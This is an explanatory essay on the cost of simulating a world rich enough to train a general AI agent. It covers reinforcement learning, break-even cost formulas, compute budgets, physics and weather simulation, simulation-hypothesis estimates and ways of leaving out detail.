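# Can a world rich enough to train a general intelligence be simulated at a practical cost?

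## The question and how its costs are counted

An AI system can learn from recorded data such as text and video, from acting in the real world, or from acting in a simulated world, where a program computes the result of each action. Systems trained in simulated worlds have already learned to control robots and to play board games and video games at a superhuman level, but those worlds contained little beyond what the task required. A general intelligence, meaning a system whose abilities carry over to tasks and situations absent from its training, may need a world that contains much more. The cost of computing that world could be anything from trivial to absurdly high, depending on what one thinks it must contain.

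### How an agent learns by acting

The usual method is reinforcement learning. An agent, the program that learns, receives an observation of its environment and chooses an action. The environment changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Each cycle is a step, and one attempt at a task from start to finish is a rollout. After a batch of steps, the training algorithm updates the agent's parameters to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

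In a classic exercise, the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart. The state of the environment is four numbers: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and turning speed of the pole. The agent can push left or right, and it earns a point for every step on which the pole stays up. At first it pushes at random and the pole falls almost at once. Some random sequences last slightly longer than others, the update makes the pushes in them more likely, and after enough rollouts the pole stays up.

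*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of the environments that researchers use for this kind of learning, separates the environment from the task. The environment has a set of possible states, a set of possible actions, and a transition function P(s′|s, a), which gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. A simulator is a program that computes this transition. The task adds a reward function, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor (how much later rewards count against immediate ones) and a rule for when a rollout ends.

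Separating the environment from the task matters for cost because one environment can serve many tasks. In the survey's example, the same maze can train an agent to find the exit, patrol the corridors or avoid traps, so the maze has to be built only once. The task also affects how much experience the agent needs. If the only reward is a win or a loss at the end of a long game, the agent has to learn which of its many actions led to the result, which generally takes far more steps than learning from a reward for every bit of progress.

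Simulation is useful because records of the real world, though plentiful, show only the consequences of what other people did. An agent that tries something different can't learn from them what would have followed. Acting in the real world does show the agent the consequences, but only in real time, and equipment, supervision and breakages cost money. A simulator can run thousands of copies of a world at once, often faster than real time. It can also restart from any state and stage a rare accident as often as the agent needs to practise it.

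For some environments, the simulation is the real thing. A program that applies the rules of Go implements the game itself, so it has no approximation error. Simulation becomes difficult when nobody can write down all of a world's rules, or when the rules are known but take too long to compute.

### Three things "rich" can mean

People who say that a general intelligence needs a rich world may mean different properties by "rich", and these properties add to different parts of the cost of simulating that world.

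One is fine physical detail, meaning how many quantities the simulator tracks and how short an interval it advances in each step. A simulator that treats a robot hand as a set of rigid parts needs a few dozen numbers. Soft fingertips raise that to thousands, and simulating every atom would take more than 10²⁵. This kind of detail increases the computation needed for every step.

Varying the situations, say by using a thousand different kitchens instead of one, need not increase the computation per step. But somebody has to design the kitchens or write a program that generates them, and the agent has to spend steps in each. The argument for doing this is that agents trained in narrow worlds tend to have narrow abilities. Luo and colleagues point to agents that get superhuman scores on one benchmark but fail badly after small changes to the environment.

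Other agents can also make a world rich. Go has no physics to simulate and its rules fit on a page, yet a good opponent keeps presenting new problems for as long as it keeps improving. But the other agents' decisions have to be computed too. If a world contains ten other agents as large as the learner, each round requires roughly ten extra decisions' worth of computation. The overhead is smaller when all the players are copies of the learner, because each copy's moves also serve as training experience.

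A world can have any one of these properties without the others. A simulation of air flowing over a wing has enormous physical detail but little variety and no other agents. Luo and colleagues argue that progress in reinforcement learning has accompanied a steady rise in the complexity of environments, away from simple physics and towards language and long-range planning. Their evidence, a classification of some 2,000 publications, fits their view that harder worlds drove the progress, but it fits about as well with the possibility that better agents prompted researchers to build harder worlds.

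### What training in a simulator costs

The total cost of training in a simulation is

B + N(e + a)

where B is the build cost, N the number of steps, e the environment's cost per step, and a the agent's cost per step, which covers both choosing the action and learning from the result. The build cost is a one-off and includes design, programming, data and checking. Since much of it consists of salaries, dollars are the convenient unit for the whole sum. For e and a alone one can often count FLOP instead, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

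The environment share, e/(e + a), is the fraction of the computation per step used to simulate the world, and it determines how much computation a better simulator could save. The cart and pole need about a hundred operations per step. A small neural network with a million parameters needs about two million operations to choose an action and perhaps four million more to learn from it, so the environment share is around 0.002%, and no improvement to the simulator would make a noticeable difference. If the same agent learned in a world that needed 54 million operations per step, the environment share would be 90%, and a simulator that needed no computation would reduce the total per step by a factor of ten.

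Counting FLOP can understate the cost of an environment, which may account for a tiny share of the FLOP but a visible share of the money. Agents usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, while many environments run on ordinary processors, which do far fewer operations per second and rent for far less. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius charges $4.50 an hour from 1 October 2026 for an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, and $0.015 an hour for one virtual processor core, excluding memory. An hour of the GPU therefore costs as much as 300 core-hours.

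### When simulation is the better purchase

A step of real experience also has a cost, r, in equipment, supervision, damage and waiting. The agent still has to choose its action and learn from the result, which costs a, so the total cost of a real step is r + a.

A simulated step rarely teaches exactly as much as a real one. The exchange rate x is the number of real steps that one simulated step replaces, for a given task and level of performance. N simulated steps then do the work of xN real steps, which would have cost xN(r + a). Simulation is cheaper if

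B + N(e + a) < xN(r + a)

or, dividing both sides by N,

B/N + e + a < x(r + a).

A simulator can cost more than it saves even if it is free to build and run, so that B and e are both zero. Suppose a real step costs 1 cent for the world and 4 cents for the agent, and two simulated steps teach as much as one real step, so that x is 0.5. Each simulated step still costs 4 cents of agent computation but replaces only half of a 5-cent real step, worth 2.5 cents, for a net loss of 1.5 cents.

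If the simulator is free, the condition reduces to x > a/(r + a), meaning the exchange rate must exceed the agent's share of the cost of a real step, which is 0.8 in this example. This threshold gets closer to 1 as the agent gets larger and more expensive. Cheap, low-quality experience is therefore less useful for a very large model than for a small one, because most of the cost of each step is the model's own computation.

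Robots tend to be at the other end. Suppose each real step costs 50 cents in wear, supervision and delay, while the agent and the simulator each cost 1 cent per step. If a team spends $100,000 building the simulator and uses it for 100 million steps, the build adds 0.1 cents per step. The threshold is then 2.1/51, or about 0.04, and simulation is cheaper even if it takes twenty simulated steps to replace one real one. If the team uses the same simulator for only 100,000 steps, the build adds $1 per step and the threshold rises to 2. The agent would then have to learn as much from each simulated step as from two real ones. That can happen, for instance when the simulator concentrates on situations that are rare in reality, but counting on it would be risky.

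The formula treats x as a constant, which is probably its least realistic feature. An agent may learn a great deal from early simulated steps but mostly the simulator's quirks from later ones, so x can fall as N grows. For a demanding enough level of performance, x may fall to zero, and then no amount of simulated experience will be enough. Once the simulator exists, B is already spent, so the choice between a simulated and a real next step depends on whether e + a is less than x(r + a) at the current value of x. It may therefore make sense to start with simulated steps and switch to real ones later. Researchers can't deduce x from a simulator's design, so they have to measure it for each task.

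### What counts as practical

A simulation can pass the break-even test and still require an impractical amount of computation. Nobody can obtain a billion years of real experience, so a simulated billion years would pass almost regardless of how much computation it took. A second test should therefore compare the simulation's total computation with the most that anyone has used to train a single AI system.

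The largest published estimate of the computation used to train an AI model is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025. The estimate comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the computation behind AI models, and is roughly 24 times its estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. If everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, 10²⁶ calculations would take about 400 million years (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*), and training Grok 4 would take five times as long.

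Epoch AI estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, at a rental price of about $2 an hour. That works out to about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI warns of significant uncertainty because its figures depend largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

Grok 4 was already the largest model on Epoch AI's list in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) invited forecasts on whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. A year later, Epoch AI still described Grok 4's training run as the largest known, which probably reflects developers' secrecy more than the size of their runs. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace continued after Grok 4,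 the largest runs of late 2026 would use a few times 10²⁷ FLOP.

The price of computation has meanwhile gone up. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows an H100 renting for about $2.80 an hour in the first three months of 2026. A Russian news report, *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), cites figures from the price tracker Silicon Data that approached $3 in August. Nebius's list price is $4.50, though a customer who needs hundreds of millions of hours is unlikely to pay list price. At $3 to $4.50 an hour, the Grok 4 run would cost between $740 million and $1.1 billion, and a dollar would buy roughly 5 to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on the same chips. A round figure of 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar is still good enough for questions whose answers differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

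A final training run is also only part of what a developer spends on computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and training in 2024, and Ostrovsky charts final runs at under a quarter of such spending at each of three developers. The rest goes to experiments and failures, and a project to train a general agent in a simulated world would surely have plenty of both. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications* puts Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which indicates the upper end of what one company can now spend. If all of that had gone into a single run, leaving nothing for customers, it would have bought nearly 10²⁸ FLOP.

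A simulation that needs up to about 10²⁷ FLOP is practical in the sense that companies already buy that much computation. One that needs 10²⁸ FLOP would strain the largest of those companies. One that needs 10³⁰ would cost about a trillion dollars, and the estimates for rerunning evolution are far higher.

Computation is getting cheaper, but slowly. According to Epoch AI, the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which makes a given computation ten times cheaper in about six years. Training runs have grown much faster because developers have also spent 3.5 times as much on them each year as the year before. At that rate, spending on a run would rise from $490 million to a trillion dollars in about six years, so the increase can hardly last much longer than that.

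The yardstick also limits how much compute each step can use. A budget of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP spread over a billion steps allows 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per step, which costs about 50 cents at the price Epoch AI assumed. Spread over a trillion steps, it allows 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per step, or a twentieth of a cent. The budget for each step has to cover both the world and the agent.

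## The cost of simulating physics exactly

Nobody knows in advance which details of the world a learner will need, so the most cautious design would be to program the laws of physics in full and let kitchens, weather and animals follow from them. In a paper on quantum computing, quoted in *Simulation Quantization* (2014), the physicist Richard Feynman described this ideal as a computer that does "exactly the same as nature". The cost depends on the scale at which the program describes matter, and the finest scale is by far the most expensive.

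### Quantum systems

The simplest quantum system has two states, such as the two directions in which an electron's spin can point. Each state has a number, its amplitude, which determines the probability of finding the system in that state. Two such systems have four joint states, three have eight, and n have 2ⁿ. A program that simulates them exactly needs an amplitude for every joint state because the systems can be entangled, meaning that describing each one separately doesn't fully describe them together.

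A quantum system of 50 two-state parts has 2⁵⁰ joint states, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. Storing an amplitude for each state, at 16 bytes per amplitude, takes 18 million gigabytes. An operation on one part changes every amplitude, at about 14 FLOP each, so it takes 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That much computation costs only a couple of cents, but each extra part doubles the amount. With 85 parts, a single operation takes as much computation as training Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With 300 parts, there are 2 × 10⁹⁰ amplitudes, about twenty billion for every atom in the observable universe. Thirty water molecules contain 300 electrons, and each electron has a position as well as a two-state spin.

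This is the worst case. Many systems have so little entanglement that a much shorter description is nearly right, and chemists often rely on such descriptions. But nobody has found an approximation that works for every system.

A quantum computer would remove the doubling. Lloyd (1996) showed that it can simulate any quantum system with local interactions to any desired accuracy. Simulating 40 spins would then take 40 quantum bits, whereas an ordinary computer would have to store about a trillion amplitudes. Measuring the quantum computer at the end yields one possible outcome rather than all the amplitudes, but that is enough for an agent, which sees only one outcome in the real world too. The number of parts is still a problem, because a gram of water would need more than 10²³ quantum bits.

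### One second of one gram of water

Molecular dynamics treats each atom as a small ball with a position and a velocity, instead of tracking quantum amplitudes. At each step, it uses an approximate formula to calculate the forces between neighbouring atoms, then moves every atom a short distance according to Newton's laws. The computation per step grows in proportion to the number of atoms, which is far less than tracking the amplitudes would require.

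But the steps have to be extremely short. The hydrogen atoms in a water molecule vibrate about once every 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and the program needs several steps per vibration, or the atoms overshoot and the errors grow rapidly. Steps are typically about one femtosecond long, so simulating one second takes about 10¹⁵ of them.

A gram of water is one eighteenth of a mole. It contains 3.3 × 10²² molecules and therefore about 10²³ atoms. Each atom has around 400 others within a nanometre. Since one calculation gives the force on both atoms of a pair, the program has to evaluate some 200 forces per atom, and at a few operations each this comes to roughly 10³ FLOP per atom per step. One second then costs

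10²³ atoms × 10¹⁵ steps × 10³ FLOP = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

By coincidence, a well-known estimate of the cost of rerunning evolution is also about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Simulating a gram of water for one second would take 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, it would cost 10²³ dollars, roughly a billion times the world's annual economic output. The Grok 4 budget would cover only five steps of the simulation, or about half of one molecular vibration. The same budget would cover a full second for 500 million atoms, which make up a cube of water 170 nanometres across, smaller than most bacteria. If price-performance kept improving by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for AI chips, the cost of simulating the full gram for a second would take over 80 years to fall to that of the Grok 4 run.

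Better methods can reduce the computation somewhat. For example, freezing the fastest vibrations allows time steps a few times longer. But a more exact calculation would take more than 10⁴¹ FLOP, because that figure is for an approximation that replaces the quantum behaviour of the electrons with a force formula. The simplest versions of this formula don't allow molecules to react with each other.

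### Turbulence and weather

A coarser simulation stores the velocity and pressure of a fluid at points on a grid instead of tracking molecules. The amount of computation it needs depends on the Reynolds number, Re, which is the fluid's speed times the size of the flow, divided by the viscosity. At high Reynolds numbers, large eddies break up into smaller ones, which break up in turn, until viscosity smooths out the smallest.

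Resolving every eddy in a turbulent flow requires a grid as fine as the smallest eddies. The ratio between the largest and smallest eddy sizes grows as Re^(3/4), where Re is the Reynolds number, so a three-dimensional grid needs about Re^(9/4) points. Finer grids also need shorter time steps, about Re^(3/4) of them, and *Influence of the spatial resolution on fine-scale features in DNS of turbulence* (2014) multiplies the two to get total work of about Re³. Doubling the Reynolds number therefore multiplies the work by eight. Real turbulence also has occasional bursts with finer structure than the average, so this rule probably underestimates the work.

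A person walking through a room might stir up a cubic metre of air at one metre per second. The Reynolds number is about 67,000, which gives 7 × 10¹⁰ grid points and about 4,000 steps per simulated second. If each point takes 10³ FLOP per step, a simulated second takes 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and costs 30 cents. The scaling rule leaves out constant factors that could easily make this ten times higher, but even that would be cheap for a volume that contains over 10²⁵ molecules. Without that increase, three simulated years would use about 6% of the Grok 4 budget, for a cubic metre of air that a kitchen robot could probably ignore.

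*Computers and turbulence* (2019) calls simulations at this level "essentially equivalent to experiments", because the equations of fluid motion are so well established. For flow between two flat walls, the number of operations grows as the 15/4 power of a Reynolds number based on friction at the wall. The first such simulation, in 1987, reached a Reynolds number of 180 with four million grid points, and one at 10,000 was under way in 2019. By that scaling, the later run needed about 3.5 million times as many operations as the first.

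The atmosphere's motions span more than nine orders of magnitude in size, according to *Exactly Divergence-free Hybrid Discontinuous Galerkin Method for Incompressible Turbulent Flows* (2020). A grid that covers nine orders of magnitude in each of three directions has 10²⁷ points, so even one operation at every point would take twice as much computation as training Grok 4.

Weather models use cells that are kilometres wide and estimate what happens inside them. Halving the horizontal spacing gives four times as many cells. The time steps usually have to be halved too, since otherwise a disturbance could cross more than one cell per step. Together, these changes require eight times as much computation, or 16 times as much if the vertical layers are also made half as thick. Going from 10-kilometre to 10-metre cells takes ten halvings and multiplies the computation by between a billion and a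 trillion. Even 10-metre cells are far too coarse to show a gust slamming a door.

### Chaos and computational irreducibility

Many people's first objection to simulating a realistic world is that the weather is chaotic, so small differences grow exponentially. If errors in a weather model double every two days, an error of one part in a million takes about 40 days to ruin the forecast, and measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds only 20 days.

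Chaos limits how long a simulation can track a particular course of events in the real world, but a simulation can still produce one that could have happened, with storms of the right strength and frequency. That is usually enough for training. An agent learning to walk in the wind needs realistic gusts, but they don't have to match the wind at any real place and time. An invented world also has no measurement error, because the programmer sets its starting state. Rounding still pushes the simulation off its mathematically exact course, but carrying more digits can keep it close, and the number of digits required grows only in proportion to the time simulated.

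Computational irreducibility is a different obstacle. Stephen Wolfram, who introduced the term in the 1980s, argued that the only way to find the future state of many systems is to compute every step leading to it. A formula can give the position of a lone planet around its star in a million years as easily as its position tomorrow. But in the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which each cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours, finding the state of a complicated pattern after a million generations generally requires computing all million.

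It is hard to prove that a physical system is irreducible. *The Slowdown Theorem* offers a proof for a particle that bounces off a perfectly sharp wedge, but no wedge made of atoms is perfectly sharp, so it is unclear how far the proof applies to ordinary objects.

Even if irreducibility is common, it only rules out skipping steps to reach an exact answer. A fast computer can still run the steps in less time than nature takes, and approximate answers about averages, such as the pressure of a gas, may take little computation. An agent in training has to act at every step, so it couldn't skip steps anyway. Irreducibility would matter more for long stretches when no agent acts, such as the growth of a forest before a rollout begins. But a designer who only wants a plausible forest can generate one directly, without simulating its growth.

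### The limits set by physics

Better computers will lower all of these costs, but physics limits how fast a computer can run. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), starts from a theorem that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. For a gram of matter, counting all its energy, including its mass, the limit is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ operations per second. Even if each FLOP took ten thousand elementary operations, this limit would allow an ideal one-gram computer to simulate the gram of water in molecular detail faster than real time. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, so the obstacles to performing the 10⁴¹ FLOP are engineering and money rather than this speed limit.

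The limit does matter for simulating the whole universe. Lloyd calculates that all the matter in the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, on 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity can also store information. A quantum computer would need at least that many operations and bits to simulate the universe, so a computer inside the universe would have to use everything in it.

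In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza (2025) estimates the energy needed to simulate the universe or only the Earth, as part of an argument against the idea that we already live in a computer simulation. He takes the most information that a region can hold before it collapses into a black hole and multiplies it by the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero.

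| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail | Information | Minimum energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ J |
| Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 10⁷⁵ bits | 3 × 10⁵² J |
| Earth at "low resolution" | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ m | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ bits | 4 × 10²⁸ J |

The first figure is some 30 orders of magnitude more than the energy in the observable universe. The second is comparable to the energy one would get by converting a whole cluster of several hundred thousand stars, and the computer would have to spend about as much again on every step. The third is only what the Sun radiates in two minutes, but Vazza finds that speed then becomes the problem. Even a black hole used as a computer would need between about one million and 100 million years per simulated second. (His lower figure in years is 14 million, but the 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds from which he derives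 it are only 1.3 million years.)

These numbers depend heavily on what Vazza requires of the simulation. The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so his full-resolution estimate allows 10²⁵ bits per atom, far more than anyone would need to describe ordinary matter. His "low resolution" is still much finer than a proton, because physicists have detected very energetic neutrinos that pass through the Earth, and a coarser simulation would get them wrong. Simulating these neutrinos also requires time steps of 4 × 10⁻³² seconds. When he lengthens the steps to 10⁻²⁰ seconds, about the shortest interval ever measured, a simulated second takes at most about three hours to compute, but the power required is still comparable to that of a quasar.

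Edge and Brown (2026) replied to Vazza in the journal that published his paper. In their account of the exchange, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they object that a simulation only has to supply what its inhabitants can notice, and can fill in microscopic details when someone looks. According to them, Vazza answered that keeping many observers' experiences consistent would soon become as demanding as simulating the planet, at least once the observers do physical experiments. They reply that he asserts this without showing it.

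Whoever is right about our own universe, the designer of a training world has an easier job, because she decides which instruments the agents get and can leave out neutrino detectors. Vazza's bounds are good evidence against simulating the Earth down to its smallest measurable details, but we can infer very little from them about the resources needed to simulate a world used only for training.

### Does undecidability rule out simulation?

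In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) claim that no computer, however large, could simulate the universe. They start from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent, mechanically checkable system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They assume that a finished theory of quantum gravity would be such a system, and that its unprovable truths would include physical facts, such as the detailed states of black holes. A simulation follows an algorithm, so in their view it would miss those facts.

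A program can simulate a system even if no theory can prove everything about how the system will behave. *Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025) illustrates this with the Game of Life. No algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will ever settle down. Yet any laptop can compute the next generation, because the rule doesn't depend on whether it will. Redden's comment is a personal research project, but the distinction is standard in computer science.

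To save the conclusion, one would need evidence that computing nature's next state from its current one requires solving an undecidable problem. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, notes that nobody has proposed an experiment with a fully specified starting state whose result a large enough computer couldn't calculate in principle. Faizal and colleagues cite proofs that some questions about matter are undecidable, such as whether a material has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. But these proofs rule out a single method that works for all materials, and they concern idealised samples of infinite size. For a finite sample, brute force gives the answer to any chosen accuracy, using the exponential amount of computation described above.

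The argument doesn't apply to approximate simulation. Faizal and colleagues accept that an algorithm could emulate the computable part of physics, and they give no reason to think that a falling cup or a closing door lies outside it. They also draw on an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human understanding goes beyond what any algorithm can do. If that were true, which most experts doubt, it would be a problem for building the agent, not for simulating its environment.

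The serious obstacle to exact simulation is therefore the amount of computation it requires. Suppose a kitchen contains 100 kilograms of matter, and each gram takes as much computation to simulate as a gram of water. Simulating one hour in that kitchen would take about 4 × 10⁴⁹ FLOP, more than 22 orders of magnitude above the 10²⁷ FLOP that a company might now buy for a large training run. Cheaper chips won't close a gap of that size in the foreseeable future. Training an agent in a simulated kitchen is affordable only if the agent can learn what it needs from a very rough approximation of a real one.

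## Which details a simulation can leave out

Simulating a kitchen atom by atom would take more computation than anyone has, and most of it would go to details that make no difference to anything a cook sees or does. Programmers have several ways to skip such details, and each fails in particular circumstances.

### Ways of computing less

Coarse-graining replaces many small-scale variables with a few large-scale ones. The air in a kitchen contains about 10²⁷ molecules, but a program that only has to predict whether the window fogs up can store one temperature, one pressure and one humidity for the whole room. This works when the large-scale variables mostly determine their own future values. The programmer has to add rules for events that are too small for these variables to capture but have large effects, such as a spark near a gas leak.

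Leaving out small scales can even make predictions more accurate. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained neural networks on a toy atmosphere in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks that saw only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them with about a seventh of the error of networks that saw everything at the finest time step. They suggest that the coarse networks learn how the fast variables affect the slow ones on average, without reproducing the rapid growth of small errors. They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, a neural weather model. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the one-hour version for 2.0 days. Part of that gap may arise because the one-hour version feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often.

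Another method is to simulate finely near the agent and coarsely far away, as video games have long done with distant scenery. A program could surround a 10-metre room with a box twice as wide, made of cells twice as wide, then surround that box with another, and so on. No box has more cells than the room, and after 21 doublings the outermost box is wider than the Earth. Larger cells also allow longer time steps, so each box needs at most half as much computation per simulated second as the one inside it, and the whole planet needs less than twice as much as the room. Simulating the whole planet at the room's resolution would take about 10¹⁸ times as much computation as simulating the room. Agents in different places each need their own fine region, so the computation required rises with the number of agents.

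A program can also wait to compute a region until an agent looks at it. Many games generate their landscapes with a fixed formula that computes what is at each place from its coordinates and a number called a seed. The same seed and coordinates always give the same hill, so the program can delete the hill when the agent leaves and recompute it when the agent returns. It only has to store the changes that agents have made.

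One computation can also serve many rollouts. If a day of weather over a valley takes 10¹⁸ FLOP and a million rollouts use the same day, each rollout's share is 10¹² FLOP. This works only for the parts of the world that agents can't affect. A million chess players can't all practise against one recorded game, because each needs replies to their own moves.

### A plausible world is enough

Chaos would prevent a simulation from reproducing our own history, but a learner doesn't need an exact copy of it. A designer can therefore check a simulator against statistics, such as how often winds of each strength occur and what pressures accompany them, rather than against the record of any particular day.

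A designer who doesn't need to reproduce history can also create events that never happened. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model to calculate how changes in the starting conditions would affect the outcome, then made small changes that turned the storm west into the United States, as Hurricane Sandy had done in 2012. The altered storm was stronger than Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower (normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013). They got similar results with four other Atlantic hurricanes. Nobody can check such a storm against a real one, so confidence in it depends on confidence in the model.

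### Bostrom's estimate

The best-known estimate that relies on leaving things out comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that if advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, we are almost certainly in one ourselves. To show that they could afford it, he estimates the computation needed for every human mind in history:

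100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds per year × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

He gives the result as roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, but these factors multiply to between 1.5 × 10³⁴ and 1.5 × 10³⁷. His argument tolerates errors of several orders of magnitude, so the discrepancy doesn't affect it. If one operation counts as one FLOP, even 10³³ is two million times the computation used to train Grok 4. A single fifty-year life, however, requires between 1.5 × 10²³ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at most about a third of that training run.

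The formula leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world around these people. Bostrom thinks this would add little because, as Edge and Brown later argued in their reply to Vazza, the simulation only has to include what its inhabitants can notice. It could omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in highly compressed form, though everyday objects in inhabited areas might have to be simulated continuously. Data on everyone's thoughts could be used to predict when someone was about to observe something. If an error still occurred, the operators could edit people's memories or rewind the simulation a few seconds and try again.

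Developers of a training world can do most of this more easily. Their program delivers every observation, so it has a complete record of what each agent has seen, and they can discard any rollout in which the world visibly broke. But Bostrom never calculates how much computation the surroundings would take, so his total isn't evidence that they would take little.

### Narrow senses don't guarantee a cheap world

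One might try to fill this gap by counting the bits a learner can perceive. Bostrom puts the maximum bandwidth of the human senses at about 10⁸ bits per second, which he treats as negligible next to the brain's computation. Over fifty years, this adds up to 1.5 × 10¹⁷ bits, or about 19,000 terabytes. If a world only has to supply that many bits, it seems that simulating it can't take much more than a modest number of operations per bit.

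However, bandwidth limits only how many bits the program must deliver, not how much it must compute to get them right. A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns any text into a random-looking number of fixed length. Computing a hash takes a few thousand operations. Finding a text with a particular kind of hash is much harder, because nobody knows a substantially better way than trying one text after another.

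Suppose an agent asks a computer in its world for a text whose hash starts with 80 zeros in binary. The answer fits on one line, and the agent can check it by computing a single hash. Finding it takes about 2⁸⁰, or 10²⁴, attempts, which together require several times as many operations as training Grok 4. Each additional zero doubles the work but barely lengthens the answer. The simulator can't skip the work by showing a random text, because the agent's check would fail. In the real world, the computers that maintain Bitcoin solve puzzles of roughly this difficulty every ten minutes.

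In the 1980s, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of the computation stored up in an object. It is roughly the time a computer needs to produce the object from its shortest description, or from one only slightly longer. A million zeros are shallow, because a very short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest description is the sequence itself, which the computer only has to copy out. A list of answers to a million hash puzzles is deep, because a short program that defines the list has to run all the searches. The only known way to produce the list quickly is with a much longer program that already contains the answers.

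That longer program suggests an alternative for the designer, who can copy deep things that someone or something else has already computed. A scan of a real forest records the results of millions of years of evolution without rerunning any of it. The designer pays for the scan once, as part of the build cost. But stored results only cover situations the designer anticipated, and an agent that can act freely will create others, such as by burning down half the forest.

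A designer can also choose the answer to a problem first and build the problem from it. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers takes almost no computation, but recovering them from the product may take an enormous amount. A world can therefore be much harder for the learner to figure out than for the program to run. Falling cups and closing doors also take little computation to simulate, because short formulas predict them well enough.

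### What resists omission

Details invented on demand have to stay consistent when the agent looks again. The program can regenerate the same hill from a stored random seed, but many facts have consequences elsewhere. If a traveller tells the agent about a bakery in the next village, the program has to include a bakery when it generates that village, and the baker should recognise a description of the traveller. Each invented detail restricts what the program can invent later, and these restrictions accumulate quickly in a world full of talkative people.

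The program also has to store the changes agents make. This takes little storage, since an agent that altered a kilobyte of the world's description every second for fifty years would leave 1.5 terabytes of changes. Working out what those changes led to can take a lot of computation. If the agent leaves milk on the table for a week, a simple rule can turn it sour. If it leaves the stove on, the fire may spread to the house next door, whose owners may call for help or come looking for the culprit. Once the consequences become this complicated, the program has to simulate the week the agent was away, at least coarsely.

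Instruments and experiments are harder still. Bostrom thinks that a view through an electron microscope usually only has to look right, because the observer can rarely check it against the rest of the microscopic world. He makes an exception for devices that use microscopic processes to produce results people can verify. His main example is the computer, which the simulation may have to represent down to each logic element. Similarly, when an agent mixes two substances for which the designer wrote no rule, the correct result may depend on a quantum calculation that can require twice as much computation with each added particle. The program can invent a result and use it consistently, which may be good enough for an agent that is learning how to experiment, but the agent won't learn any real chemistry.

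A simulated world's inhabitants probably take more computation than anything else in it. A shopkeeper who only quotes prices takes a few lines of code, but one who bargains, remembers insults and teaches an apprentice needs something like a mind. Bostrom considers "shadow-people", simulated only well enough to fool the fully simulated people, but admits that it isn't clear how much computation this would save. A language model can now play such a part convincingly for a while, but the simulation has to run the model every time the shopkeeper speaks.

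### Learned emulators of the weather

When the physics is known but slow to compute, a neural network can learn to imitate the results. Weather forecasting is the best-tested example. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather that combines a physics simulation with observations. Such networks take the current state of the atmosphere and predict its state, typically 6 to 24 hours later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input extends the forecast to days or weeks. The networks contain no programmed equations of motion. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report an earlier estimate that skilful forecasting from data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records, but about 40 years turned out to be enough.

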